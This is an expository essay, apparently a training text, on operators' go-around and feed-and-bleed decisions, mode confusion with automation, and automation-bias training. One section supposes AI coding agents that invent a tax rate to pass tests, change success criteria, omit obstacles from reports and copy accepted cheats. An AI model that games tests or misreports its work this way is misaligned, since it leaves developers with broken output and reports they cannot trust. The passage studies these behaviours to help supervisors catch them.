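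An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high or not properly set up for landing when it reaches a certain height, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. Airlines generally require the pilots to go around, that is, to climb away and try again. In a 2017 report for the Flight Safety Foundation, Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis reported that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around.

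Nearly all the others end in an ordinary landing. An exception was a Southwest Airlines flight into Burbank, California, in March 2000. The Boeing 737 came in steeply and touched down at about 182 knots, more than 40 knots above its target speed. It ran off the end of the runway, through a fence and onto a city street. Nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the excessive speed, the steep descent, and the crew's failure to abandon the approach when it did not meet the airline's criteria.

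Going around costs far less than feed-and-bleed cooling, and pilots practise it regularly, so expense and unfamiliarity can't fully explain their reluctance to do it. Experience is probably part of the reason. Pilots who have landed safely from many untidy approaches have good reason to expect to land safely again, and they are usually right.

### When the risk justifies the cost

An operator should give up the lesser goal if the probability of an accident, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of acting. This can be true even when an operator who expects no accident is usually right.

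Suppose, with invented figures, that a go-around costs $5,000 in fuel and delay, and that running off the runway would cause a loss of $100 million. The expected loss from landing equals the cost of going around when the probability of an accident is 5,000 divided by 100 million, or 1 in 20,000. If landing from a particular kind of unstable approach ends in an accident once in 2,000 times, a pilot who always continued would land safely the other 1,999 times, but the expected loss from each landing would be $50,000, ten times the cost of going around.

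Going around also carries some risk, which the calculation should include. If one go-around in 100,000 led to an equally bad accident, that would add $1,000 to the cost, and going around would still be a much better choice.

The decision at Davis-Besse was harder, because the supervisor could wait and act later if the repair failed. In a hypothetical case, a reactor has lost its feedwater. Feed-and-bleed would cost $10 million in cleaning and lost output, and damage to the core would cost $5 billion. The crew has a 90% chance of restoring feedwater in the next five minutes, so waiting has an expected saving of $9 million (90% of $10 million). But if the repair fails, the crew will start feed-and-bleed five minutes later, when it is less likely to work.

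| | Expected saving from waiting five minutes | Added chance of core damage if the repair fails | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $9 million | 1% | 10% × 1% × $5 billion = $5 million | Wait |
| Five minutes later | $9 million | 5% | 10% × 5% × $5 billion = $25 million | Start feed-and-bleed |

Waiting is right the first time but wrong the second because less time is left, even though the repair looks just as promising on both occasions. A supervisor who decides by whether feedwater is about to return will wait both times. If someone has worked out the deadline beforehand, the crew can track the remaining time on a clock.

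There are other reasons to set thresholds like these in advance. As with late pump tests, an analyst with plenty of records can estimate a risk that nobody could judge from their own experience. The losses from acting are certain and immediate, while the accident is only a possibility, so someone who is busy and under pressure may easily give the losses too much weight. When the threshold is low, nearly every action will turn out to be unnecessary, so managers need to accept the losses beforehand, as they would with a stopping rule for a hot bearing.

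To work out a threshold, people must assign a numerical value to deaths and contaminated land, which many will dislike doing. They can value these losses above any sum in the example, but this only lowers the probability at which the operator should act.

Supervisors also need to rehearse acting on a threshold. The Davis-Besse supervisor had practised feed-and-bleed cooling on a simulator and was confident that it worked, but he found it hard to decide to start it. An exercise gives no practice at that decision if the instructor begins by announcing that it is time for feed-and-bleed. If the instructors had rehearsed the decision with the plant's real instruments, they might also have discovered that nobody could read 8 inches on that gauge.

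### Following procedures and using judgment

Roth and colleagues set out three ways to read their results. If procedures should cover every contingency, these were deficient and needed rewriting. If procedures are meant only to prevent damage to the core, and not to handle each fault in the best way, these were adequate. Crews following them by rote would eventually have reached a step that protected the core, so the extra reasoning crews did was unnecessary and possibly undesirable. The third reading is that no one can foresee every combination of faults, so crews will always need judgment to fill the gaps. The researchers favour this reading but accept that their results do not settle the matter.

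There are good reasons to follow the procedures. In each scenario, at least one crew, or roughly 10%, had serious trouble identifying the problem, and the procedures would have protected the core anyway. Crews' own judgment was also sometimes wrong. At the plant where feedwater came back, two crews attributed the falling pressure to normal cooling, unaware that the relief valve was leaking, and so at first decided against safety injection.

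But crews who followed the steps by rote would have let conditions get considerably worse before doing anything about the leak. One crew would have kept repeating the same steps, and others would have cut off the feedwater they had just restored. The NRC drew a similar conclusion from Davis-Besse, where so many things failed that the plant was outside the conditions its designers had planned for. It wrote that detailed step-by-step procedures are not a practical way to handle such events, and that operators' training and understanding are the key to success.

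That is compatible with its request for more precise instructions, because the two apply to different decisions. Designers knew that a plant might need feed-and-bleed cooling and could work out in advance when to start it. They could not have listed every way in which 12 malfunctions might combine. A firm trigger is right for a costly step that someone has foreseen, especially when the person in charge has a reason to delay it, but unforeseen combinations require judgment.

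Crews can also depart from a step in a way that limits the damage if they are wrong. In the simulator study, one supervising operator reached a step whose wording would have sent his crew to the procedure for a burst steam generator tube, although the radiation monitors showed no sign of one. He told the shift supervisor that he was going to deviate, explained what was wrong with the step, and waited for approval, which gave the supervisor a chance to object. The step did contain an error, which the plant later corrected. A crew that also keeps checking the colours of the safety functions should notice a mistaken judgment before it does much harm.

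### What to teach

Roth and colleagues recommend teaching operators how the plant's systems affect one another, what the plant's goals are, and how to achieve them. They also recommend teaching the reasoning behind the procedures, including how the procedures rank goals and when a crew should move from one goal to another. In simulator exercises, operators would have to judge whether a step suits the situation and use their discretion. Roth and colleagues based these recommendations on what crews found difficult, and did not test the training.

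Operators should know exactly where they have discretion. An instructor could go through the emergency procedures with a crew, find every "may" and every "if conditions degrade", and ask what the crew is free to do at each one. If crew members disagree, the procedure probably needs rewriting. A clearer version of the safety injection caution would leave the choice to the crew but require them to make it. With invented numbers, it could read: "You may start safety injection at any time. If vessel level falls below 70% and you do not expect feedwater within ten minutes, the shift supervisor must decide whether to start it."

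Supervisors should also learn the side effects of each major action, including how hard it is to undo. Closing the block valve had almost no downside, so a crew that merely suspected a leak could reasonably try it. Safety injection needed more thought. Two exercises could teach trainees when to use it, both with a leaking relief valve and a lost heat sink. In the first, feedwater is a few minutes away and the vessel level is falling slowly, so the crew should probably wait. In the second, the feedwater pumps will take hours to repair and the level is falling fast, so the crew should inject. Trainees who have learned only "inject when there is a leak" or "wait for the criterion" will get one of the exercises wrong.

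To practise using triggers, crews need to practise the moment of decision. The stopping-rule exercise with the hot bearing can be adapted by replacing the dispatcher's request for power with a repair that always seems two minutes from success. The instructor should sometimes disable the most convenient display. Crews can learn to commit themselves aloud and early: "It's 1:44. If no water is flowing by 1:50, we start feed-and-bleed." Someone other than the supervisor should watch the clock. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater Event* (2008), a chapter from its training material, shows that instructors can still use that night as a case. It would be worth pausing the story just before 1:49 and asking trainees to decide before they hear that the pump started.

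Finally, everyone should know who decides. At Davis-Besse, the shift supervisor was on the telephone to the operations superintendent while the decision was pending, and the NRC thought the call had contributed to the delay. The supervisor needs the authority to take the costly step without asking anyone, much as grid operators can cut off customers to save the network. Other members of the crew need to know what they can do when the supervisor hesitates. Many airlines let either pilot call for a go-around and require the one who is flying to carry it out. A control room could adopt the same rule for its most important triggers. An operator who sees the plant pass the limit could then say "start feed-and-bleed", and the crew would have to begin.

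## When the automation pursues a different goal from its operator

Pilots on an unstable approach have to choose between landing and going around. Sometimes the automation is already doing one while the pilots attempt the other. This can happen even when the automation is working as its designers intended, because it may be pursuing a goal that the operator does not share or does not know about.

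An unnoticed mode change can leave the automation pursuing a different goal from its operator. A mode is a setting that determines which target the automation works towards and how it responds to the controls. Mode confusion occurs when an operator acts as though the machine is in one mode when it is in another. A built-in protective rule can also cause a conflict, for example by sending a drone home when its battery is low, whatever the operator is doing. A conflict may also arise because the target is a measurable substitute for the real purpose. On the imaginary night shift, a controller could hold the output at exactly 180 megawatts while a turbine bearing overheated.

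In all these situations, the operator has to detect that the machine is pursuing a different goal and work out why. The operator can then yield to the machine, redirect it to another target or disconnect it.

### A robot with a low battery

Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, used a protective rule to create a conflict between operator and robot. Thirteen French defence staff with experience of operating robots used a joystick and a video link to steer a robot outdoors to within 1.5 metres of a target and read a short message on each side of it. During this task, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot began to drive itself back to base. Participants could override the return by moving the joystick, but only until they let go.

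On the screen, the battery icon turned orange above the words "Low battery", the mode label flashed twice, and the mission display changed to "Back to base". The participants had practised this failure once during training. The researchers had told them to let the robot return to base if it happened, and had checked that they understood.

Nine of the 13 kept steering the robot back to the target. Its behaviour surprised them, but they said afterwards that they had not noticed any of the three signs. The eye tracker showed that none of them looked at the battery icon during the 50 seconds they had to detect the failure. The other four noticed the low battery, understood what the robot was doing and let it continue.

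During the conflict, the nine spent 95% of their viewing time on the video, compared with 82% for the four. Their heart rates were about 17 beats a minute above rest, compared with 3 beats a minute for the four. Dehais and colleagues think that the conflict caused stress and narrowed the nine's attention. But the nine had been looking more and more at the video since the mission began, and nobody did the same task without a conflict, so the task itself may explain much of the narrowing. Thirteen people are also too few to show how common this behaviour is. Still, the nine had learned the right response and did not use it, because they did not realise that the situation had arisen.

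### A landing and a go-around at the same time

The pilots of China Airlines Flight 140 knew they had a problem but did not understand it. On the evening of 26 April 1994, the first officer was landing the Airbus A300 by hand at Nagoya, Japan. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the lever that starts a go-around. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path. The captain noticed and told him to cancel the go-around, but the crew never managed it. According to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account of the accident by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, pilots could cancel go-around mode by selecting another mode, but not by selecting landing mode, which this crew wanted.

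One of the pilots then engaged the autopilot, perhaps expecting it to bring the aircraft back down. The autopilot was still in go-around mode, so it commanded a climb while the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend.

The pilot and the autopilot were moving different parts of the tail. The control wheel moves the elevators, hinged flaps at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot can tilt the whole tailplane, which has about three times the elevators' area. For around 30 seconds, as the first officer pushed the nose down with the elevators, the autopilot tilted the tailplane the other way, from 5.3 degrees to its limit of about 12.3. The two movements offset each other enough to hide how far out of balance the aircraft was.

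At about 700 feet the crew disconnected the autopilot, but the tailplane stayed where it was. The aircraft was flying slowly, so a system that protects against stalling increased the thrust. Because the engines hang below the wings, the extra thrust pushed the nose up. The captain took over, still hoping to land, but could not get the nose down and decided to go around. With more power and the tailplane still tilted, the nose rose to about 53 degrees above level. The aircraft climbed to about 1,730 feet, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

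Japan's official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996) found no malfunction that contributed to the crash. It concluded that the crew had not had enough training to understand such a complicated system. On the instructor's checklist for the first officer's simulator course, a demonstration of misusing the autopilot in a go-around was ticked, but the investigators could not establish what it involved. The captain's checklist was out of date and did not include the demonstration. The simulator he trained on reportedly did not reproduce what happens when a pilot pushes against the autopilot in go-around mode.

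The manual may have confused the pilots further. It described pushing against the autopilot as a protection in case the autopilot malfunctioned, but prohibited it when the autopilot was working normally. It did not explain how to tell which situation they were in.

### Detecting, diagnosing and choosing

In both cases the operators had a physical clue. The robot rolled away whenever its operators released the joystick, and the aircraft's control wheel was unusually hard to push. An operator who has to keep making the same correction should suspect that the automation is making the opposite one. Instructors could teach operators to stop after the second correction and read the mode display aloud. None of these researchers tested that habit, but it takes only a few seconds.

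To diagnose the conflict, the operator needs to know which mode the machine is in, what goal it is pursuing and what triggered that mode. A second person can help only if the two share what they know. At Nagoya, the first officer did not tell the captain that he could not change the mode or that the wheel was resisting him. The captain repeated his instruction without checking whether it had worked. Crews could practise saying something like "I've selected landing mode, the display still shows go-around, and the wheel is very heavy."

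An operator who misreads what a machine is doing can override it when it is already doing what the operator wants. Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, analysed the crash of a Watchkeeper military drone at West Wales Airport in June 2018. The drone touched down, but its automatic landing system did not sense the ground, so it abandoned the landing and began to climb. The crew were watching video from a camera that pointed backwards to protect its lens. They saw grass and concluded that the drone had landed on it. One pilot pressed the button to abort the landing, although the drone had already aborted it, and cut the engine about two seconds later. The drone, then 40 feet up, glided across a road into a tree. The screen had displayed an alert about the aborted landing, but it was easy to miss.

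Operators are usually right to yield to the automation when the reason for a protective rule still holds, as it did for the robot's battery. Yielding can also be right when they cannot tell what is going on, provided the machine's action is easy to reverse. At Nagoya, letting the aircraft go around would probably have delayed the landing by a few minutes and required another approach.

An operator who redirects the automation by giving it a new target should not assume the change has worked until the display confirms it. Disconnecting the automation is better when its target is wrong and cannot be changed quickly. But the operator then takes over the machine in whatever state the automation left it, such as with an aircraft's tailplane at its limit, and should check that state before doing anything drastic.

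Overpowering automation without disconnecting it is dangerous because the automation keeps working towards its own target. In September 1993, the automatic system of an Air France Boeing 747 started a go-around at Tahiti while the pilot was trying to land. The pilot held the thrust levers back by hand and continued the landing. One lever then slipped free and moved to full power, and the aircraft veered off the runway into a lagoon. Everyone got out, with four minor injuries. The FAA advises pilots to disconnect an automatic flight system if they have to keep overriding it.

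When operators don't have time to diagnose a problem, they should avoid actions they can't undo. The Watchkeeper crew could have let the drone climb for another ten seconds and still cut the engine if necessary, but once they had cut it at 40 feet, they couldn't restart it in time.

### What Patriot crews learned to trust

Yielding is riskier when the machine is a weapon. Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the 11 supposed ballistic missiles that Patriot units engaged were actually a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and both were shot down. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, blames this partly on the Army's naive trust in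 the system.

Mode confusion led to the loss of the F-18. After the Tornado incident, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could take a second look before it fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But in automatic mode the system would fire as soon as a launcher was ready, and it destroyed the F-18. The officer either did not know which mode the units were in or forgot.

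The improvised safeguard had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. Crews who improvise a safeguard should therefore work out which commands now have a different effect, and tell everyone who gives those commands.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes much of that training as drills of the form "if you see X, then do Y". A missile symbol on the screen is only the system's classification, but a crew trained this way treats it as an instruction to engage. Acting on a wrong classification is a commission error. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the general who requested the Army's study was worried about crews' "unwarranted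 trust in automation".

Even a very accurate system can produce many false warnings. Suppose a hypothetical system correctly classifies 99% of missiles and 99% of aircraft. On a day with 100 of each, it will label 99 missiles and one aircraft as missiles, so nearly all its missile warnings will be correct. On a day with 10 missiles and 1,000 friendly aircraft, it will correctly label about 10 missiles but also mislabel about 10 aircraft, so about half its missile warnings will be wrong. A crew that has learned only that the system is 99% accurate will trust it equally on both days.

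Hawley and colleagues argue that crews need to know the facts and rules of air defence, how to judge what to do in a given situation, and which buttons to press. The courses they observed taught the facts and the buttons but gave little practice in judgement. They recommend that crews work through realistic scenarios, review their decisions with an instructor, and keep training until they are highly skilled. They also cite advice to teach operators how reliable the automation is, what makes it fail, and when it is likely to fail.

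For example, an instructor could show a crew two tracks with the same missile symbol. One comes from a known launch site and appears on other radars, while the other appears on only one radar, near a route that friendly aircraft use. The crew would explain what they would do about each track and what else they would want to know. They should also practise deciding when to use automatic mode, because once a ballistic missile is on its way, there is too little time to make every decision by hand.

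These recommendations draw on the Army's inquiries, the researchers' observations of training and studies of expertise in other fields. Hawley and colleagues did not test a new course. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he may have been inclined to see the incidents as proof that he was right. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a later desktop course that gives less experienced crew members practice making such decisions.

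### AI agents that reach the wrong target

An AI coding agent's goal can conflict with the developer's without any change of mode, because a program can pass its tests and still not do what the developer wants. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that prints invoices, but the file of tax rates is missing. The agent could report that it is stuck, or it could make up a tax rate that satisfies the tests and truthfully report that every test passed, even though the invoices would be wrong.

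Park and colleagues analysed online discussions in which some developers complained that agents changed the criteria during a task. An obstacle that an agent leaves out of its report can be harder to catch, because everything in the report may be true.

Supervisors should learn to ask for more than confirmation that the work is finished. They can require every agent to state what it could not find or do, what it used instead, and whether it changed the tests or any other measure of success. They should also explain the task's purpose at the start, for example by telling the agent that an honest report of a missing file is more useful than a program that only appears to work.

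An agent that leaves an obstacle out of its report may leave it out of the list too, so supervisors also need evidence that the agent did not produce. They could calculate one invoice by hand, run a test the agent has never seen, or open the tax file themselves. For work that cannot be undone, such as sending the invoices to customers, they should make these checks before the agent goes ahead.

Supervising a team of agents may be even harder. If the agents can see one another's work, one might copy a teammate's cheat after seeing it accepted, and might then cheat on new tasks too.

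A supervisor who suspects that agents are more likely to cheat after seeing a cheat accepted can check those agents first. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 agents in a team of 100 have seen a cheat accepted, and that 40% of them go on to cheat, compared with 2% of the rest. Four of the 10 would then cheat, along with about two of the other 90, so checking the 10 would find roughly two-thirds of the cheats with a tenth of the work of checking everyone. Rejecting one cheat and letting the team carry on may not be enough, because other agents may already have copied it. A more cautious supervisor would find out which agents had seen the cheat, replace them with new ones that had not, and check the next few tasks especially closely.

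### When to change the machine instead

Operators can learn all this and still miss a conflict if the display hides it. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, gave 23 people the robot task, all with the same training. Of the 12 who used the normal display, only four let the robot go home, and the other eight never knew they had a decision to make. For the remaining 11 people, the screen removed the video for one second, showed an explanation of the robot's behaviour for three seconds, then showed both together for another three. All 11 noticed the low battery, and 10 let the robot go. The other person believed there was enough power left and deliberately carried on, which may have been a bad decision.

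The 12 people with the normal display seem to be mostly the same ones as in the 2012 experiment, judging by their ages and education, so they do not independently confirm the 2012 result. The new display also had advantages it might not have elsewhere. The researchers knew which failure was coming, and the robot stopped while the video was off, which an aircraft could not do. Even so, the display alone made a large difference. When most trained operators miss the same warning, changing it will probably help more than repeating the training.

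The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission took a similar view of the Nagoya crash. It wrote that there is "a limit to how thoroughly a crew can be taught" to handle such situations, and called for a review of the system's design. Three other crews had already fought the autopilot of an A300 or the similar A310, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, and recovered. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot during a go-around if a pilot pushed the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force. But Airbus only recommended the change, and China Airlines planned to make it when the flight computers next needed repair, which none did before the crash.

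A design change can also remove information that operators need. Airbus originally planned for the A300-600 to sound a warning whenever the tailplane was moving. The British regulator wanted the warning to sound less often during automatic landings, so Airbus switched it off whenever the autopilot was in command. The warning was therefore silent at Nagoya while the autopilot moved the tailplane to its limit. Designers should test a change with operators in a simulated conflict as well as in normal use.

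Sometimes the system's goal needs changing. A test that compares each invoice with the official tax rates would stop an agent from passing with an invented rate, and would be more dependable than teaching developers to spot invented rates. A warning a few minutes before the robot had to leave might let the operator finish examining the target and still get the robot home.

Operators need training until a better design is in place, and afterwards for any conflicts it does not prevent. After Nagoya, the FAA gave airlines 10 days to add a warning to their flight manuals and 60 days to modify the computers. Even on a modified aircraft, pilots below 400 feet could push against the autopilot during a go-around without disconnecting it. They had to know to disconnect it themselves and then check the tailplane.

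## Practising with failures and competing tasks

A pilot may know that an autopilot has to be disconnected and still push against it at 300 feet. To act on what they know, operators have to notice when it applies, usually while they are busy with something else, and then do something that takes time or reduces output. They can practise both, but how much they gain depends on which failures occur during practice.

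### Faults that the automation misses

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. A complacent supervisor may miss a problem because the system gave no alert (an omission error) or follow a recommendation that is wrong (a commission error).

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people become less complacent if the automation fails during their training. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and recent trends. Each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and vanished after ten seconds, which let the software record what they checked. They also had to write down a reading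 every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared.

All the students first learned to find faults by hand. The experimenters then told them that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. When the students practised with the aid, it caught all ten faults for half of them and missed two for the other half. The experimenter used the second group's own notes to tell them how many faults they had spotted.

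The test lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to respond before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had met missed faults in training. The groups were tiny, but the difference is large. The percentages suggest that about eight of ten students made the error in the first group and two of 11 in the second, after the researchers excluded one student for ignoring instructions. The students who had met missed faults also checked more when nothing seemed wrong, clicking about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

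Three faults later the aid missed another, and this time the groups hardly differed, at 22% and 18%. The warned students had apparently learned from one missed fault during the test what the others had learned in training. Failure exposure, the practice of letting automation fail during training, may therefore do more to move operators' first omission error from work into training than to reduce how many they make later. This is very useful if the first missed fault at a plant could wreck a turbine, but less so if the automation often misses small faults, because operators will soon find that out at work.

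### Wrong diagnoses

On the last fault of the test, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and their training made no difference. The aid had already missed two faults in every student's session. The students who noticed had learned that it could overlook a fault, but most did not conclude that it could also misidentify one.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Students who experienced these false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did not check the gauges more often while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people became more careful about the function they had seen fail, but not about the other.

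It is sensible to distrust only the function that failed, since a bad fuel gauge is no reason to distrust the radio. But it means that an instructor can't rely on one kind of failure to teach trainees about the others. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the automation performs. For a coding agent, this could mean separate exercises in which the agent misses an error, attributes an error to the wrong file, and makes a repair that breaks something else.

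Practising only one type of failure may even leave people badly prepared for another. In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated plant. The automation was fully reliable for some of them, missed faults for others and misdiagnosed faults for the rest. A week later, they all faced one fault that the automation missed and one that it misdiagnosed. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept the wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors overall than missed faults did, so a course with time for only one type of failure should probably use wrong diagnoses.

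The best evidence that exposure reduces commission errors comes from a larger study with the spacecraft simulation. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, told all 88 participants that the aid was not perfect. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. For everyone, it then diagnosed five or 20 faults correctly before giving a wrong diagnosis at the end. The table shows how many people followed that final diagnosis.

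| Correct diagnoses before the last, wrong one | Had not met a wrong diagnosis | Had met one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (about half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Over the whole experiment, one early failure cut commission errors by more than three-quarters, but nearly all of the difference came from the shorter sessions. After two hours, three people in one group and two in the other made the error, which is too few to show whether the protection had lasted. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports on the same 88 people, so the two papers should not count as separate confirmations.

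The participants' checking is better evidence that the effect lasts. In the two-hour sessions, people who had met an early failure looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and this gap did not close. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and slowly recovered, but they kept checking. To find out whether training has worn off, instructors should therefore look at what operators check instead of asking how much they trust the machine.

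### Looking without seeing

Five of the 11 people who made the error in the table had checked everything and still followed the wrong advice. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of the five could not say correctly. Three reported a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low, perhaps because the aid's diagnosis implied a normal flow. In the first experiment in the same paper, 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading. Those who caught the mistake had spent longer than usual on the readings that did not fit the diagnosis.

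Trainees taught a rule such as "always check three gauges" can therefore click on all three without really checking any of them. A better exercise would have trainees say what they expect before they open a gauge, then read the number aloud. For example, a trainee might say: "If the aid is right, the nitrogen flow is normal. If it's below normal, I won't order this repair." Nobody in these experiments tried this, but it would make trainees compare the reading with the diagnosis, which the people who made the mistake seem not to have done.

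### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of properly examining the evidence. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

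This is compatible with the experiments that support failure exposure, in which Manzey also took part, because training can reduce an error without preventing it. Even after meeting missed faults in training, 18% of the students overlooked the next one. That is a large improvement on 80%, but still far too many if the fault could kill someone. Failure exposure also differs from simple practice, because a failure teaches people that checking is worthwhile, whereas more hours with an aid that works can teach them that it is a waste of time.

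The experiments therefore suggest that exposing trainees to failures can reduce particular errors for some hours, but the review gives reason not to rely on it alone. If a missed alarm would be unacceptable, a plant needs a second alarm that works independently of the first. Adding a second person may help less than managers expect, since the review found the same bias in teams. Nearly all the evidence on exposure comes from students who were new to the task, so we can conclude little from it about operators who have watched the same automation work for ten years.

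According to the review, complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automation for the operator's attention. Almost anyone will therefore look vigilant in an exercise where they only have to watch for the failure. Instructors should add interruptions typical of the job, such as phone calls, log entries and a colleague asking for a decision.

Practising with failures can also make people check too much. The aid in the 2008 experiment missed two of ten training faults, far more than would be acceptable in most plants. If a real system sends 200 messages in a shift and an operator who has learned to distrust it spends a minute checking each one, the checks take three hours and 20 minutes, leaving less time to notice anything else. Trainees should learn the system's actual failure rate, if anyone knows it, and save thorough checks for messages where a mistake would have serious consequences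 or be hard to reverse.

Telling trainees how well they are doing may not teach them how reliable the automation is. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), people worked with automation whose reliability changed, and received immediate feedback on their own performance. They did better when the automation was more reliable, but their trust did not rise and fall with its reliability. An instructor could display a separate tally of how often the automation was right, so that trainees don't have to infer it from their own scores.

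### Shifting the emphasis between goals

Operators also need practice at dividing their attention between goals. In emphasis-shift training, trainees do the whole task every time, but the instructor changes which part they should concentrate on. Gopher, Weil and Siegel tested this in *Practice under Changing Priorities* (1989) with Space Fortress, a video game built for research on learning. Players steer a ship, attack a fortress and deal with mines, and beginners struggle to do all three. For part of their training, some players concentrated on steering, some on the mines, and some on each in turn, while others played without special instructions. Those who practised both emphases did best, and they kept their advantage after the instructions ended.

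One explanation is that people who play without such instructions settle early on one way of dividing their attention and never find out that another would work better. A player told to concentrate on steering learns how much better their steering can get and what happens to the mines in the meantime. An operator likewise needs to know how much better the system can do on one goal and what happens to its other goals in the meantime.

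Some evidence suggests that the skill transfers. Gopher, Weil and Bareket reported in 1994 that Israeli Air Force cadets who had spent ten hours on the game did better in later test flights than cadets who had never played it. This comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from shifting emphasis rather than just playing the game.

Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues (2010) tested the method on a task closer to control-room work. They taught about 40 trainees to run a simulated process, using either emphasis shifts or repeated drill, and tested them again some weeks later. Drill better prepared trainees to diagnose faults they had practised, while emphasis shifts better prepared them to keep the system under control. A course can use drill for known faults and emphasis shifts for running a plant that has several goals at once.

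At a power station, trainees could do four simulated start-ups. In the first they would concentrate on reaching full output on schedule, in the second on warming the turbine evenly, and in the third on saving fuel. After each of these runs they would write down what happened to the other two goals. In the fourth run they would manage all three. A trainee might discover that warming the turbine evenly takes only six minutes longer, much less than they had feared. Knowing this can make the safer choice easier, as it may have done for the students in the water-plant experiments who were good at the safe start-up.

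The instructor should shift the trainee's attention between goals without changing the safety limits. Trainees who are allowed to overheat the turbine while concentrating on the schedule are practising the wrong thing. The method also doesn't determine which goal should come first. A game combines everything the player does into a single score, but an operator has no such score for weighing fuel use against a cracked turbine blade.

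### Surprises in pilot training

Experienced people can perform a response well in training but badly when they need it. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that regular training covers: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure at take-off. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when the events were presented as they usually are in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came without warning.

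The pilots had plenty of practice at responding but little at recognising that they needed to respond. The study shows that the usual training transfers poorly to surprise events, but it does not show what would work better.

Landman and colleagues (*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, 2018) had two groups of pilots practise dealing with an aircraft that was hard to control. One group did predictable exercises that were much the same each time, while the other did varied exercises that came without warning. In a later surprise test with a new problem, the second group was better at applying what it had learned. The groups were small, and because the second group's training was both more varied and more surprising, it is unclear which difference helped.

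Varying the failures teaches people which features of a situation matter. If the engine always fails at the same speed, a pilot may learn to react to the speed instead of the failure. Unannounced failures also give people practice at interrupting what they are doing. But beginners who have never performed a response will gain little from being surprised into it, so it makes sense to announce only the first few exercises.

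Sessions without failures are useful too. If every simulator session contains exactly one failure, trainees will wait for it and then relax. In a course of 12 sessions, an instructor could include no failures in four sessions, one failure in five sessions and two failures in three sessions, in random order. Trainees would then have to keep checking after the first failure, and they would finish some sessions without finding out whether they would have caught one.

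Supervisors will probably still need this practice as automation becomes more capable. van Paassen (2024) argues that simulator training with automation and equipment failures will still be needed when AI supports the automation. However, instructors will find it harder to choose the failures, because they can list the ways a valve can stick but not all the ways an AI agent can misunderstand a request.

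### Training people to work with autonomous machines

Some autonomous machines are so new that few instructors have worked with them. McConville, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Load-Based Curriculum Adaption in Human-Machine Teaming Training Scenarios*, propose a way to build a course anyway. In their example, a supervisor uses a remotely controlled boat to round up underwater drones and lead them home. Four factors, each scored from 0 to 4, make this difficult: the number of drones, how widely they are scattered, the number of obstacles, and the size of the obstacles.

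A route-planning program then finds a gradual path of 20 scenarios from the easiest, with four zeros, to the hardest, with four fours. The first few add drones and scatter them more widely, the middle ones add the obstacles, and the last ones combine everything. After each scenario, the software assesses how well the trainee did and how hard they worked, using heart rate, skin conductance and a questionnaire. A trainee who coped easily moves on, while one who was overwhelmed gets a simpler scenario.

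The paper describes this method without testing it on trainees. In its example, the screen always shows everything accurately and the only aim is to get the drones home in time, so a trainee could finish all 20 scenarios without meeting a misleading display or a goal worth giving up. Course designers could add two more scores, one for how badly the automation misleads the supervisor and another for how much the supervisor gives up by making the safe choice. They should also shuffle the later scenarios, because trainees can anticipate what comes next on a smooth path.

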